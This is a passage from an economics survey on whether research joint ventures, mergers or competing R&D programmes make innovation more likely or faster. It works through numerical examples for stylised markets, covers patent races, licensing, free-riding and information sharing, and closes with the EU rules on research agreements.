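The two laboratories may also discover different products. D'Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues (2026), in *Mergers and Investments in New Products*, analyse a merged firm that runs both laboratories equally and can sell both products if both succeed. They find that a merger between the only two firms raises research effort exactly when the second product adds more to the merged firm's profit than each independent firm would earn if both succeeded.

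A second success could be valuable to a joint venture too, for instance if the members could combine two designs into a better one. Suppose a second success added 3 to the members' combined profit in Market B, while rivals would keep their designs to themselves and earn the same as before. The venture's condition would gain a term, 3q, and the venture would beat the rivals at any level of difficulty above 13, instead of only above 20.

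### When the chance of success is fixed

Other models take the probability of success as given and show when firms would want to cooperate. *Uncertain R&D Outcomes and Cooperation in R&D* (Kabiraj and Kabiraj, 2019) sets out several of them in the same notation. Each laboratory costs a fixed amount R and succeeds with probability p, whoever owns it.

In Marjit's model (1991), a venture runs only one laboratory and the members split its cost. They prefer this to separate research when

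p × (1 − p) < R / [2 × (escape value − catch-up value)].

The left side is largest when p is one half, so firms cooperate if success is very likely or very unlikely, and may run separate projects if p is in between. In Market A, with R equal to 1, they prefer the joint venture when p is below 0.15 or above 0.85.

Separate research is attractive when p is near one half because it often leaves exactly one firm with the innovation. In Market A, the two firms together earn 17 when this happens. A single shared laboratory gives them either 18 or 8, which averages 13 when p is one half. When p is close to 0 or 1, separate laboratories would probably both succeed or both fail, so the firms might as well save the cost of one.

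Firms may prefer a joint venture even when it makes innovation less likely. With p at 0.9, each firm in Market A expects 8.00 after research costs in the venture and 7.86 on its own, so both prefer the venture. But closing one laboratory lowers the probability of innovation from 0.99 to 0.90.

Combs (1992) assumes that a venture keeps both laboratories. Only one of several possible projects works, and each laboratory can try one. Rivals choose without knowing each other's choice, so they may pick the same project, while a venture always picks two different ones. With four projects, each laboratory's probability of success, p, is 0.25. The probability of innovation is then 0.44 for the rivals and 0.50 for the venture.

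| Type of venture | Rivals' innovation probability | Venture's innovation probability | When firms prefer the venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory (Marjit) | 2p − p² | p | p is very low or very high |
| Two laboratories with independent outcomes | 2p − p² | 2p − p² | Competition is not intense |
| Two laboratories on different projects (Combs) | 2p − p² | 2p | Competition is not intense, or p is high enough |

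Combs considers intense competition, where a new product is worth more to a monopolist than to two competing sellers together. Firms then cooperate only if p is high enough. With identical goods, quantity competition and a straight-line demand curve, p must exceed one fifth, which means at most four possible projects. With ten projects, a venture would raise the probability of innovation from 0.19 to 0.20, but the firms would refuse it. Working separately, they would rarely choose the same project, so the venture would avoid little duplication, and they would lose part of the monopoly profit by sharing a discovery.

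A high chance of success favours cooperation in Combs's model because rivals often duplicate each other's successful project, and a venture avoids this without doing any less research. It counts against cooperation in the model where firms choose their effort, because there a high chance of success means that rivals are working hard partly to avoid falling behind, and a venture removes that motive.

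Marjit's middle range depends on limiting the venture to one laboratory. In Market A, two independent laboratories that share their results always give the firms a higher expected profit than two that don't, because 18 is more than 17. If the venture could choose how many laboratories to run, it would run both when p is between 0.11 and 0.89 and one otherwise. The firms would then prefer the venture to separate research at any p.

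Kabiraj and Kabiraj also find that, in Marjit's model, patents and the chance to license a discovery make firms keener to work separately, while easy imitation makes them keener to cooperate.

### When firms know their own chances better than their rival's

Chatterjee and Kabiraj (2023), in *Cooperative vs. Non-cooperative R&D under Uncertain Probability of Success*, extend Marjit's model to firms that may differ in research ability. Each firm has either a high or a low chance of success and knows only its own. A joint venture runs one laboratory, whose chance of success is that of the better member.

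They find that a weak firm prefers a venture whenever a strong one does, and may also want one when a strong firm would rather work alone. The weak firm expects its partner to be better than itself on average, while the strong firm has nothing to gain from its partner's ability.

Their market has the same form as Market A. Suppose a strong firm has a 60% chance of success, a weak firm has a 30% chance, the two types are equally common and a laboratory costs 1. A strong firm then expects more alone (7.77) than in a venture (6.50), while a weak firm expects more in a venture (5.75) than alone (4.71).

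The weak firm's figure of 5.75 is based on an average partner. But if strong firms refuse, any firm that agrees to a venture must be weak. Against a rival known to be weak, a weak firm in this example expects 5.34 alone and only 5.00 in a venture, so it should refuse too. Private knowledge about ability can therefore prevent a venture that each weak firm would have wanted to join if it expected an average partner. Here that makes innovation more likely, because two weak firms working separately have a 51% chance of success, compared with 30% for a single shared laboratory.

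## Does cooperation bring a discovery sooner?

In the models so far, each firm chooses its research once and then succeeds or fails. But sometimes firms will almost certainly find the answer eventually, and what matters is how soon. The battery consortium, for example, wanted a prototype in about three years.

Economists model the timing of a discovery as a race. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) introduced a model in which each firm's spending sets its hazard rate, h, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. The first firm to succeed wins the prize. With a hazard rate of 0.28 a year, a laboratory has a chance of about 0.28/365 of succeeding on a given day. The hazard rate doesn't rise with experience, so a laboratory that has searched for ten years is no closer to success than one with the same rate that has just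 started.

In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start. An extra rival makes each firm less likely to win and so less willing to spend, although the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) replaces the upfront payment with a running cost, c(h), which each firm pays until one of them makes the discovery. An extra rival then also shortens the time for which each firm has to pay, so each firm searches faster, which reverses Loury's result that each firm spends less.

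The running cost suits laboratories that can stop work when the race ends, so the examples here use it.

### Two rules for how fast to search

When two laboratories each have a hazard rate of h, their rates add up to 2h. The chance of a discovery by date T is

1 − exp(−2hT),

and the average wait is 1/(2h). The chance of success approaches certainty if the firms search for long enough, so cooperation can change only the date.

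Let r be the discount rate, which measures how much less a firm values money that arrives a year later. If a firm searches at rate h and its rival at rate g, the value to the firm of being in the race is

V = [h × (winner's prize) + g × (loser's prize) − c(h)] / (r + h + g).

A firm that makes the discovery receives the winner's prize but gives up V, because the race is over. It therefore raises h until the cost of a little more speed, c′(h), equals what it would gain by winning now:

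c′(h) = (winner's prize) − V.

A joint venture running both laboratories has a similar rule, but it receives the joint gain whichever laboratory succeeds:

c′(h) = (joint gain) − (value of the venture before the discovery).

In Market B, the winner of the race gains 7, the loser loses 1 and the members of a venture gain 10 between them. Treat these as lump sums that arrive on the day of the discovery, and suppose that r is 0.1 and c(h) is 10h² a year. If a secure patent keeps the loser from ever using the innovation, the rivals' rule becomes 30h² − 6h − 0.7 = 0, and the venture's becomes 20h² + 2h − 1 = 0. The last column of the table covers rivals who can copy a discovery immediately, so that winner and loser both gain 5. (All the calculations for particular markets are original.)

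| Market B | Rivals, secure patent | Joint venture | Rivals, instant imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per laboratory | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Average wait in years | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Chance of discovery within three years | 82% | 66% | 45% |
| Firms' combined expected gain, after research costs | 2.7 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

In the project-choice model, the venture is more likely than the rivals to find the innovation in Market B because competition there is weak. But in the race model, a venture between the same firms takes a year longer on average to make the discovery than rivals competing for a secure patent.

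### Why soft competition is no longer enough

Consider what it costs a rival to go on searching for another year instead of winning today. At the rivals' hazard rate of 0.28, it bears three costs:

- It waits for its prize of 7, which costs 0.70 at a discount rate of 0.1.
- It pays another 0.80 to run its laboratory.
- It runs the risk that the other firm wins. The difference between winning and losing is 8, and at a hazard rate of 0.28 this risk costs 2.26.

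The total is 3.76 a year. For a venture searching at the same pace, waiting for its larger prize would cost 1.00 and running two laboratories would cost 1.60, for a total of 2.60. The venture's total is lower because it runs both laboratories and loses nothing when one makes the discovery before the other. Delay would only postpone its prize, whereas a rival that delays could lose the prize altogether.

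A comparison of these costs shows when a venture is faster. If h is the rate that each rival would choose, the venture searches faster exactly when

r × (joint gain − escape value) + c(h) > h × (PI0 − P0I).

The first term is positive when competition is soft. The second term reflects that a venture stops paying for both laboratories when it finishes early, while a rival considers only the cost of its own. The right-hand side represents the fear of losing the race. The condition applies to any running cost that rises at an increasing rate with h. With such a cost, the venture always keeps both laboratories open and runs them equally hard, because splitting the effort achieves the same total hazard rate at a lower cost than concentrating it in one laboratory.

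The fear of losing matters less when the discovery is far off, because a rival is then unlikely to win in any given year. Suppose research in Market B were ten times as expensive, so that c(h) was 100h². The rivals' hazard rate would fall to 0.032 and the venture's to 0.037. The chance of a discovery within ten years would be 48% with rivals and 52% with the venture. The two are equally fast when c(h) is about 51h², and the average wait is then a little over eight years. As in the models with independent laboratories, a venture in a market with soft competition does best on problems that are hard to solve.

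Patience also slows a venture much more than it slows rivals. If r is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the venture's hazard rate in Market B falls from 0.18 to 0.14, while the rivals' stays at about 0.28. Research costs less in this model when it is done slowly, so a patient venture has little reason to hurry, while rivals have to hurry however patient they are.

#### Is faster better?

Loury found that, with a fixed number of firms, each spends more on research than is best for society. This result does not count any benefit to society beyond the winner's prize, so it mostly reflects the harm the firms do to each other. In Market B, the rivals lose more than half of what they could have earned together by rushing.

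In Market A, the rivals race too fast even when the benefit to consumers is counted. The winner gains 12 and the loser loses 3, so each rival chooses a hazard rate of 0.51, which gives a 95% chance of a discovery within three years. The venture's hazard rate is 0.18, the same as in Market B. A planner who counted consumers and gave the innovation to both firms would choose 0.27, which is faster than the venture but much slower than the rivals.

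Consumers in Market A would also prefer to wait for the venture. The rivals' discovery comes almost two years earlier on average, but consumers gain only 4.5 from it, compared with 10 from a shared one. With benefits discounted at 10% a year, the venture's research is worth 7.8 to consumers today and the rivals' research 4.1. These figures would be misleading for something like a vaccine in an epidemic, where a two-year delay might destroy most of the benefit.

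The race model also assumes that both firms start immediately. Leung and Kwok's *Real options game models of R&D competition between asymmetric firms with spillovers* describes a model by Weeds (2002) in which firms choose when to start and the value of the innovation fluctuates. In some cases, both firms delay because each fears setting off a race. Competition may therefore delay the start of research, even if rivals search intensely once they begin.

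### How quickly can the loser copy?

The two columns for rivals in the Market B table are extremes. Most discoveries can be copied eventually, but not on the first day.

In *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, Reinganum (1982) gave the winner and an imitator separate payoffs and allowed firms to change their effort during the race. She found that a larger payoff for the winner speeds up research and a larger payoff for the imitator slows it down. Firms do some research even when the two payoffs are equal, because success is uncertain and a firm that waits may find that its rival never succeeds. If research were certain to work, each firm would rather let the other do it. This uncertainty is why rivals facing instant imitation in Market B still have a hazard rate of 0.10.

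*Uncertainty, spillovers, and cooperative R&D* (Miyagiwa and Ohno, 2002) added joint ventures to this kind of model. *The free-rider problem and the optimal duration of research joint ventures* (Miyagiwa and Sissoko, 2013) summarises the argument that, because an innovation eventually becomes common knowledge, it helps if the firms that will benefit share its cost from the start.

The strength of this argument depends on how long "eventually" takes. Suppose the loser in Market B stops its own research and copies the innovation after a fixed delay. Until then the winner earns the profits of a lone innovator, and afterwards both firms earn PII.

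| Delay before the loser can copy | Rivals' hazard rate | Chance of discovery within three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 45% |
| 2 years | 0.12 | 53% |
| 5 years | 0.16 | 62% |
| 10 years | 0.20 | 71% |
| 20 years | 0.25 | 78% |
| Never | 0.28 | 82% |

The venture's chance is 66% in every row, so it is faster than the rivals if copying takes less than about seven years. In Market A, where there is more to gain from being alone, the venture is faster only if copying takes less than about 2.8 years.

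These thresholds are easier to use than the probability of a leak in the one-shot models, because firms often have some idea of how long it takes to copy a competitor's product. They also show why the comparison depends so much on the strength of patents. A venture could bring a discovery sooner than competing programmes in an industry where firms copy each other's products within a couple of years, but later in an otherwise identical industry where patents last for twenty.

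### What if outsiders can join the race?

In all these examples, only two firms can do the research. *Cooperative R&D under uncertainty with free entry* (Erkal and Piccinin, 2010) lets any number of firms enter both the race and the product market, and allows a venture to include only some of them.

An earlier version of the article, Erkal (2007), *Cooperative R&D under Uncertainty with Free Entry*, reports that forming a venture has no effect on the total rate of innovation if some outsiders still take part in the race, but raises the rate if none do.

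Firms outside a venture join the race as long as they expect to cover their costs, and they expect to earn less when others are searching quickly. If the venture's members slow down, entry becomes more profitable, and new firms enter until the industry's total rate of search returns to its earlier level. Outsiders all stay out only if the venture searches at least as fast as the whole industry did before, because entry is profitable at any slower pace.

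So the venture in Market B is slow only if no other firms could start their own programmes. This agrees with the earlier four-firm example, where a venture did much better when its members still had competitors outside it. But free entry is a strong assumption, because few companies could have decided in 1991 to start a car battery programme, and entry can be enormously expensive in pharmaceuticals or chip-making.

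Erkal and Piccinin also find that, under free entry, cooperation can be profitable only if the members share their results. If a research cartel only limited its members' spending, outsiders could take their place. Even with sharing, large ventures are the least likely to be profitable, and Erkal and Piccinin suggest that these may be the ones to subsidise.

### Learning from failure

A constant hazard rate implies that firms learn nothing from failure. This assumption is reasonable if they know the innovation is possible. If they don't, every year without a discovery gives them a reason to doubt that it is possible.

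Suppose two firms initially see a 50% chance that a new kind of battery can work, and that if it can, they would find it at the rates in Market B. After three years without success, rivals that each search at a rate of 0.28 a year should put the chance at 16%. A joint venture that searches at 0.18 a year per laboratory should put it at 25%, because it has searched less intensively.

Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* models a race in which firms don't know whether the innovation is possible. A firm's effort equals the effort it would make if it knew the innovation was possible, multiplied by its current estimate of the probability that it is. With more rivals, effort is higher at first, but firms also lose optimism faster, so effort later falls below what it would have been with fewer rivals. Hussain's example is cold fusion. Laboratories rushed to reproduce it after an announcement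 in 1989, most of them failed, and research then fell to a low, steady level.

A race can therefore look very productive in its first years and then stop, while a slower programme is still running. A three-year comparison, like the one for Market B, would favour the race.

#### Who should try the new method?

Firms can also learn from failure that they should try something else. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?* (Das and Klein, 2020) models two firms that choose at every moment between an established method and a new one. The established method produces a breakthrough at a known rate. The new method is faster if it is good and never works if it is bad. It is good for both firms or for neither, and each firm can see what the other is trying. Neither method costs extra, so the firms decide only where to direct their research. The total prize is fixed, and a stronger patent gives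 the winner a larger share.

If the firms are equally able, cooperation makes no difference. A cartel here means two firms that maximise their joint payoff. Rivals and a cartel both use the new method until they become too pessimistic about it, and they switch at the same point however strong patents are.

The results differ when one firm is better at using the new method. The stronger firm behaves the same way in a cartel as in competition, but a cartel moves the weaker firm to the established method earlier than that firm would move by itself. When competing, the weaker firm stays with the new method longer because it prefers to make the breakthrough itself, and because it benefits when its failures discourage the stronger firm from continuing with that method. Stronger patents make the weaker firm persist even longer. Competition therefore leads to more duplication, with both firms using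 the new method when one of them should have moved.

Das and Klein also conclude that the cartel moves the weaker firm too soon, and that the breakthrough comes earliest with patents of medium strength. The second conclusion appears to be wrong. Their benchmark for the fastest search has each firm use whichever method gives it the better immediate chance of success, which ignores what happens later if it fails. Since research costs nothing extra in their model and the total prize is fixed, the cartel cares only about when the breakthrough comes, so it would be odd for the cartel to choose to delay it.

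For example, suppose the established method works at a rate of 0.2 a year for either firm, while the new method, if it is good, works at 0.8 for the stronger firm and 0.4 for the weaker one. The discount rate is 0.1, and both firms start out 80% sure that the new method is good. In every case, the stronger firm stays with the new method until its confidence that the method is good falls to 25%.

| Arrangement | Weaker firm leaves the new method when confidence falls to | Average wait in years |
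|---|---|---|
| Cartel, or rivals who split the prize equally | 74% | 1.58 |
| Rivals, winner gets 60% (the best patent strength according to Das and Klein) | 50% | 1.63 |
| Rivals, winner gets everything | 42% | 1.65 |

The cartel is the fastest of the three, and no other switching point for the weaker firm would shorten the average wait by more than a day. If the new method is good, the stronger firm will probably succeed with it soon anyway. If it is bad, only the established method can work, so it helps if one firm is already using it.

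Cooperation brings the discovery about two to three weeks sooner, a tiny gain compared with the year the venture lost in Market B. But the two results come from different models. Das and Klein hold the amount of research fixed and ask which projects it goes to, while in the race there is only one method and firms choose how hard to work. A venture of unequal firms could well choose better projects than rivals would and still finish later, because it puts less effort into them.

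### Sharing results along the way

Firms can wait until one of them has made some progress and then decide whether to share it, instead of agreeing at the start to share everything. Erkal and Minehart (2007), in *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development*, model a project with several equally difficult steps. A firm has to complete the steps in order and earns nothing until it has finished the last one. Each firm runs one laboratory at a fixed speed and can only continue or drop out for good. A firm that is ahead can sell its results to the other, so the firms share whenever sharing raises their combined profit.

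Erkal and Minehart find that if the lagging firm would never drop out, the incentive to share declines as the project nears completion. Early on, which firm will finish first is still very uncertain, so sharing one step only slightly reduces the leader's chance of a monopoly. Near the end, sharing a step gives away a monopoly that the leader already has or is about to get.

Suppose two firms are working on a project with two steps, and each firm's laboratory completes a step at a rate of 0.3 a year. A permanent monopoly would be worth 10, and two competing sellers would be worth 8 together. The discount rate is 0.1, and each laboratory costs 0.1 a year to run. When one firm has finished the first step, the firms' combined value is 6.8 if they share the result and 6.2 if they don't, so they share it. If one firm then finishes the second step, their combined value is 8.0 if they share that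 result and 8.25 if they wait for the other firm to catch up, so they don't share it.

Sharing the first step brings the product to market sooner. When two laboratories are working on the last step, the product arrives after an average of 1.7 years, compared with 2.5 years when only one has reached that step. The firms refuse to share only after the product exists. Sharing at that point would not speed up its arrival, but it would give buyers a second seller.

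Cooperation looks better here than in Market B, partly because the laboratories' speed is fixed. Firms that expected to share the first step might work less hard on it.

The pattern can reverse if the firm that is behind might give up. If running a laboratory in the same example costs 0.8 a year instead of 0.1, a firm that falls a step behind drops out unless the leader shares. The leader keeps the first step to itself because it can expect 5.5 alone, while sharing would give the two firms only 4.6 together. If both firms had completed the first step, however, they would want to share the second, because sharing would save the cost of a long search for something already known. Expensive research can therefore prevent firms from sharing the first step, even though sharing it would have brought the discovery sooner.

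For the same reason, stronger patents can make sharing more or less attractive. They make it harder for a lagging firm to invent around the leader's discoveries. Erkal and Minehart find that sharing generally becomes less attractive if this causes the lagging firm to give up, and more attractive if it doesn't. If the firms could collude when selling the product, they would always want to share, since neither would have a monopoly to lose.

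### Starting with competition and ending with collaboration

The funder, rather than the researchers, may decide whether they cooperate. A government agency, a large company or the management of a venture that pays for two teams can decide when to stop one project and move everyone to the other.

*Fostering collaboration* (Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2025) analyses this choice for a single organiser and two agents, each of whom wants their own project to be selected. Continuing both projects lets the organiser change course as it learns more about them, but any effort spent on the losing project is wasted. In the model, the organiser can't pay the agents to cooperate.

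The best rule is to let the two agents compete until one project is far enough ahead, and then have both work together on that project permanently. The lead required changes over time.

This differs from the joint venture in Market B, which coordinates the laboratories from the start and so loses the pressure of a race. An organiser following Deb and colleagues' rule keeps that pressure until it is clear which project is better, then stops the duplication. Independent firms would find the rule harder to follow. An organisation can assign its losing team to the winning project, but a firm that loses to a competitor has no reason to help that competitor finish unless it will share in the result. Even firms that have agreed to share may contribute less than they promised because, as Miyagiwa and Sissoko point out, partners can't easily judge the quality of one another's work.

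## Do firms choose the arrangement that makes innovation most likely?

Firms set up joint ventures to make money, and a venture can make money by saving on research as well as by finding the innovation more often. In Market A, it does only the first. If borrowing costs nothing extra and no knowledge leaks, a venture lowers the innovation probability from 0.545 to 0.500 but raises the firms' combined expected profit, after research costs, from 9.5 to 11.1. (The calculations for particular markets are again original.)

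Ending duplication accounts for 1.43 of the increase, about nine tenths of it. Another 0.10 comes from sharing discoveries that one firm would otherwise have kept to itself, since the pair earns 18 when both have the innovation and 17 when only one does. The last 0.04 comes from dropping the projects between 0.500 and 0.545, which would have cost slightly more than they brought in.

Neither firm has a reason to refuse the joint venture, because each expects a profit of 5.53 in it. Without the venture, even a firm that funded all the middle projects would expect only 5.00, and its rival would expect 4.49.

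### When does a venture pay?

Brunner and colleagues work out how profitability depends on the intensity of competition:

- **Soft:** every venture raises both the firms' profits and the innovation probability.
- **Moderate:** every venture that raises the innovation probability is profitable, but some profitable ventures lower it.
- **Intense:** a venture can raise the innovation probability and still be unprofitable.

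They show that profitable ventures can lower the innovation probability in markets close to soft competition. A short argument extends this to the whole moderate range. A venture could fund each project the rivals would have covered, but only once. It would then spend less than the rivals, and the two firms would earn at least as much from each discovery, because under moderate competition two innovators together earn no less than one innovator and a rival without the innovation. The venture would choose a different plan only if that paid more. So firms in moderate competition always gain from a venture, even if it makes innovation less likely.

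With intense competition, sharing costs the pair something each time a single firm would have innovated. Brunner and colleagues show that a venture which raises the innovation probability is still profitable if

(increase in probability) × (joint gain) > (chance that exactly one rival would have innovated) × (PI0 + P0I − 2PII).

The next table compares four markets without borrowing costs or leaks. In the third, firms compete on price and sell closer substitutes than in Market B. P00 and PII are again 4 and 9, and a lone innovator earns 19.6 while its rival earns 0.3. The fourth market has identical goods and is otherwise the same as Market A.

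| | Market B | Market A | Price competition, g = 0.8 | Price competition, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | soft | moderate | intense | intense |
| Innovation probability, rivals | 0.412 | 0.545 | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| Innovation probability, venture | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Firms' combined profit, rivals | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| Firms' combined profit, venture | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
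| Consumers' expected gain, rivals | 3.4 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Consumers' expected gain, venture | 4.3 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 0 |

The firms gain more from a venture in Market A than in Market B, although only the one in Market B makes innovation more likely. Their enthusiasm for a venture is therefore no evidence that it will help innovation. In the third market the firms gain 1.6 and consumers lose 1.0. In the fourth the firms would refuse a venture, which is just as well for innovation. (Consumers there gain nothing either way, because a lone innovator charges them almost exactly what they paid before.)

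Firms can also refuse a venture that would have made innovation more likely. Suppose that a lone innovator earns 18, two innovators earn 1 each, firms without the innovation earn nothing, and 95% of lone discoveries leak. The probability of innovation is then 0.156 if the firms compete and 0.167 if they form a venture. But the venture would cut their combined profit from 0.30 to 0.18, because the one lone discovery in twenty that stays secret earns 18, compared with a total of 2 when both firms have the innovation.

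When money is scarce, private and public interests can coincide even in Market A. In the earlier example with an interest rate of 50% and a budget of 0.75 per firm, the venture raises the innovation probability from 0.444 to 0.453 and the firms' combined profit from 9.8 to 11.0.

### Why consumers gain when the probability rises

The earlier result that consumers benefit from any venture that raises the innovation probability takes only a few lines to prove. Let G1 be their gain when one firm has the innovation and G2 their gain when both do. If rivals both fund projects up to t2, and at least one of them funds projects up to t1, consumers expect to gain

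t2 × G2 + (t1 − t2) × G1.

As long as G1 is smaller than G2, this is less than t1 × G2. A venture that reaches t gives consumers t × G2, because both members always receive the discovery. If t is larger than t1, consumers must be better off with the venture.

The argument is not exact, because some of the rivals' innovations reach consumers through only one firm. In Market A, consumers therefore do better with the venture if its probability of innovation is above 0.490, and it is 0.500. In the market with closer substitutes, the threshold is 0.542 and the venture's probability is still 0.500, so consumers do worse with the venture.

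An authority could therefore let firms choose between a joint venture and separate research when competition is soft, but not when it is moderate or intense. The possibility of licensing complicates this conclusion even when competition is soft.

### Selling the innovation afterwards

Firms can share a discovery without agreeing to do so in advance, because one firm can make it alone and then sell the other a licence. Brunner and colleagues assume that the innovator makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The rival will accept any fee that leaves it with at least P0I, so the innovator ends up with 2PII − P0I.

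In Market B, that raises the payoff from innovating alone from 11 to 15, and the gain from 7 to 11. The rivals then fund projects up to 0.524, compared with 0.500 for the venture. In Market A, the payoff rises from 16 to 17, and the innovation probability rises from 0.545 to 0.565.

The innovator's gain with a licence exceeds the joint gain by P00 − P0I, the harm that an unshared discovery does to the rival, because the rival pays both for the improvement and to avoid competing without it. So if firms are willing to license and borrowing costs nothing extra, a joint venture never makes innovation more likely than competing programmes do, however soft the competition.

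This depends on the innovator's bargaining power. In Market B, a licence raises the two firms' combined profit by 4, from 14 to 18. A lone innovator gains more than the venture's 10 only if it keeps more than three quarters of that increase. If the firms split the increase equally, the rivals' probability of innovation is 0.474, which is again lower than the venture's.

Firms also stop licensing when competition is intense enough, because the innovator then earns more by keeping the discovery to itself. Brunner and colleagues relate this to a 1985 finding by Katz and Shapiro that firms that compete by choosing how much to produce license small innovations but not large ones. A royalty (a fee for each unit sold) can make a licence more attractive, because it raises the licensee's costs and softens competition. The royalty strengthens the motive to search but leaves consumers with higher prices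 than a fixed fee would.

Even where licensing is possible, the firms prefer the venture. In Market B, they expect a combined 10.1 from separate research with fixed-fee licences and 11.1 from a venture. Licensing makes innovation more likely than the venture does and gives consumers a slightly higher expected gain (4.5 rather than 4.3), but it doesn't stop the firms from paying for the same projects twice.

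Even when rivals can expect licence fees, a venture can be more likely to innovate if borrowing is expensive. Suppose the interest rate in Market B is 50% and each firm has a budget of 1. The probability of innovation is then about 0.44 if rivals divide the middle projects equally and 0.50 if the firms form a venture. But Brunner and colleagues find that licensing makes the conditions for the venture's advantage stricter. In Market A, the interest rate above which a venture is more likely to innovate rises from 20% to 30%.

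### Would a merger do better?

Like a venture, a merged firm avoids duplication, but it stops searching when a project costs more than the increase in a monopolist's profit. In Market A, the gain is 11.25 and the probability of innovation is 0.529, the same as for the colluding venture described earlier. The table compares the four arrangements in Market A, assuming fixed-fee licences.

| Market A | Separate research | Separate research with licences | Joint venture | Merger |
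|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation probability | 0.545 | 0.565 | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| Firms' combined profit | 9.5 | 9.5 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
| Expected consumer surplus | 12.9 | 13.7 | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Total | 22.4 | 23.2 | 24.1 | 20.2 |

The firms like the merger best and separate research least, but innovation is more likely under either form of separate research than under the merger or the joint venture. The joint venture has the lowest probability of innovation of the four arrangements but the highest total of profits and consumer surplus, because it avoids duplicate research and gives any discovery to two competing firms.

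With identical goods and quantity competition, the monopolist's gain is always nine eighths of the joint gain. A monopolist passes on half of a cost reduction to its customers, while two competing firms pass on two thirds. A merger can therefore raise the innovation probability where a venture can't. It does so whenever the cost reduction is less than two sevenths of demand net of cost. (In Market A it is half.)

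A higher innovation probability is a poor reason to allow a merger if a venture would achieve most of the same increase. In Market B, the innovation probability is 0.412 with separate research, 0.500 with a venture and 0.518 with a merger. Expected consumer surplus is 10.3, 11.2 and 7.1 respectively. Compared with separate research, a merger raises the innovation probability by 10.6 percentage points, but a venture would raise it by 8.8 without ending competition.

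Brunner and colleagues conclude that firms proposing a merger should have to show that it would help innovation and that a joint venture would not have the same effect. Limited money strengthens their case, because a venture and a merged firm both spend exactly their pooled budget when it is neither very small nor very large. In Market A, with 50% interest and a budget of 0.75 per firm, both spend 1.50 and have a 0.453 chance of a discovery, so the merger would raise prices without improving that chance.

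#### Small, steady improvements

Many mergers involve firms that keep improving existing products instead of searching for one breakthrough. In *Horizontal Mergers and Incremental Innovation*, Bourreau, Jullien and Lefouili (2026) find that such a merger can raise or lower the incentive to innovate. They suggest screening mergers by comparing two ratios. If a firm raises its price and loses sales, the price diversion ratio is the share of those lost sales that would go to its merger partner. If the firm improves its product and gains sales, the innovation diversion ratio is the share of those gained sales that would come from the partner.

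The first ratio matters because a merged firm can raise its prices more if customers who leave one of its products mostly buy the other. Each sale then earns more, so the firm has more reason to attract buyers with a better product. The second, the innovation diversion ratio, matters because a merged firm gains little from sales that it takes from itself. According to a summary by the Toulouse School of Economics, a merger is likely to reduce innovation that makes products more attractive when the second ratio is larger than the first. Unless knowledge leaks between the firms or the merger brings other savings, it is likely to harm consumers.

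In the linear model behind Market B, an improvement draws customers from the rival in the same proportion as a price cut does, so both ratios are 0.42 and the screen does not flag a problem. That result is consistent with the rise in the innovation probability from 0.412 to 0.518, but consumers still lose. Because the screen covers only innovation, an authority that relied on it alone would miss the effect on prices.

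Firms outside the merger also respond. D'Annunzio and colleagues find that when two of three firms merge, the third has a stronger incentive to develop new products at any given level of research by the others. An assessment of only the merging firms' research would omit this effect.

### Members who leave the work to others

The figures for ventures assume that members do the research they promised. If each member pays for its own share of the projects and nobody can check the work, the outcome is the same as sharing without joint planning. Each member skips any project that costs more than the 5 it would gain itself, and the innovation probability falls from 0.500 to 0.333 in both markets.

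The venture can avoid some of this by paying an outside laboratory, as the battery consortium did when it contracted battery developers. The laboratory may still shirk, but no member can save money by doing less than its share. Members can also put their scientists in one building. Both are harder when the research depends on knowledge that each firm keeps in its own laboratory.

A fixed end date is another possible remedy. Miyagiwa and Sissoko link the best length of a joint venture to this free-rider problem. The race model for Market B shows one way an end date can help. Let V be the value to a member of staying in the venture. The member raises its effort until the marginal cost of speed reaches 5 − V, because it receives 5 from a discovery but gives up V. When effort is hidden and the venture has no end date, V is 3.0. This makes waiting attractive, so each laboratory has a hazard rate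 of only 0.10, compared with the 0.18 that would be best for the pair.

Now suppose the venture ends after three years, and the firms then race each other for a secure patent. That race is worth only 1.3 to each firm. As the end date approaches, V falls towards 1.3 and a member has more to lose by not finding the innovation in time. Each laboratory's hazard rate rises from 0.12 to 0.18.

| Market B, race model | Chance of discovery within three years | Average wait in years | Firms' combined expected gain |
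|---|---|---|---|
| Venture, members can check effort | 66% | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Venture, hidden effort, no end date | 45% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Venture, hidden effort, ends after three years | 58% | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Rivals with a secure patent | 82% | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The end date cuts the average wait by more than two years, partly because members work harder before it and partly because they race after it. But it lowers the firms' combined gain from 6.0 to 5.2, so they wouldn't choose it on their own. If the date arrived without a discovery, they would want to extend the venture, and a date they expect to extend has no effect on their effort. In this example, an outsider, such as a government paying part of the cost, would have to make the date binding.

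### What the law requires

Article 101(1) of the European Union's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A joint venture that operates as a full business of its own may come under the merger rules instead. For other research agreements, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) provides a block exemption, so an agreement that meets its conditions is lawful without individual approval. The Regulation took effect in July 2023 and lasts for 12 years.

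It sets these main conditions:

- **Access to results.** Every member must have full access to the final results, including patents and know-how, as soon as they are available. Members may pay each other for unequal contributions, but not so much that the payment blocks access.
- **Access to existing knowledge.** If the members will use the results separately, each must let the others use any know-how they can't do without.
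- **Market share.** If the members compete, their combined share of the market must not exceed 25%, as Norton Rose Fulbright, in *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*, explains. A firm counts as a competitor if it would realistically have entered within three years without the agreement. There is no limit for firms that don't compete.
- **No severe restrictions.** Members may not fix the prices they charge customers, limit output or sales, or stop each other from doing research in unconnected fields.

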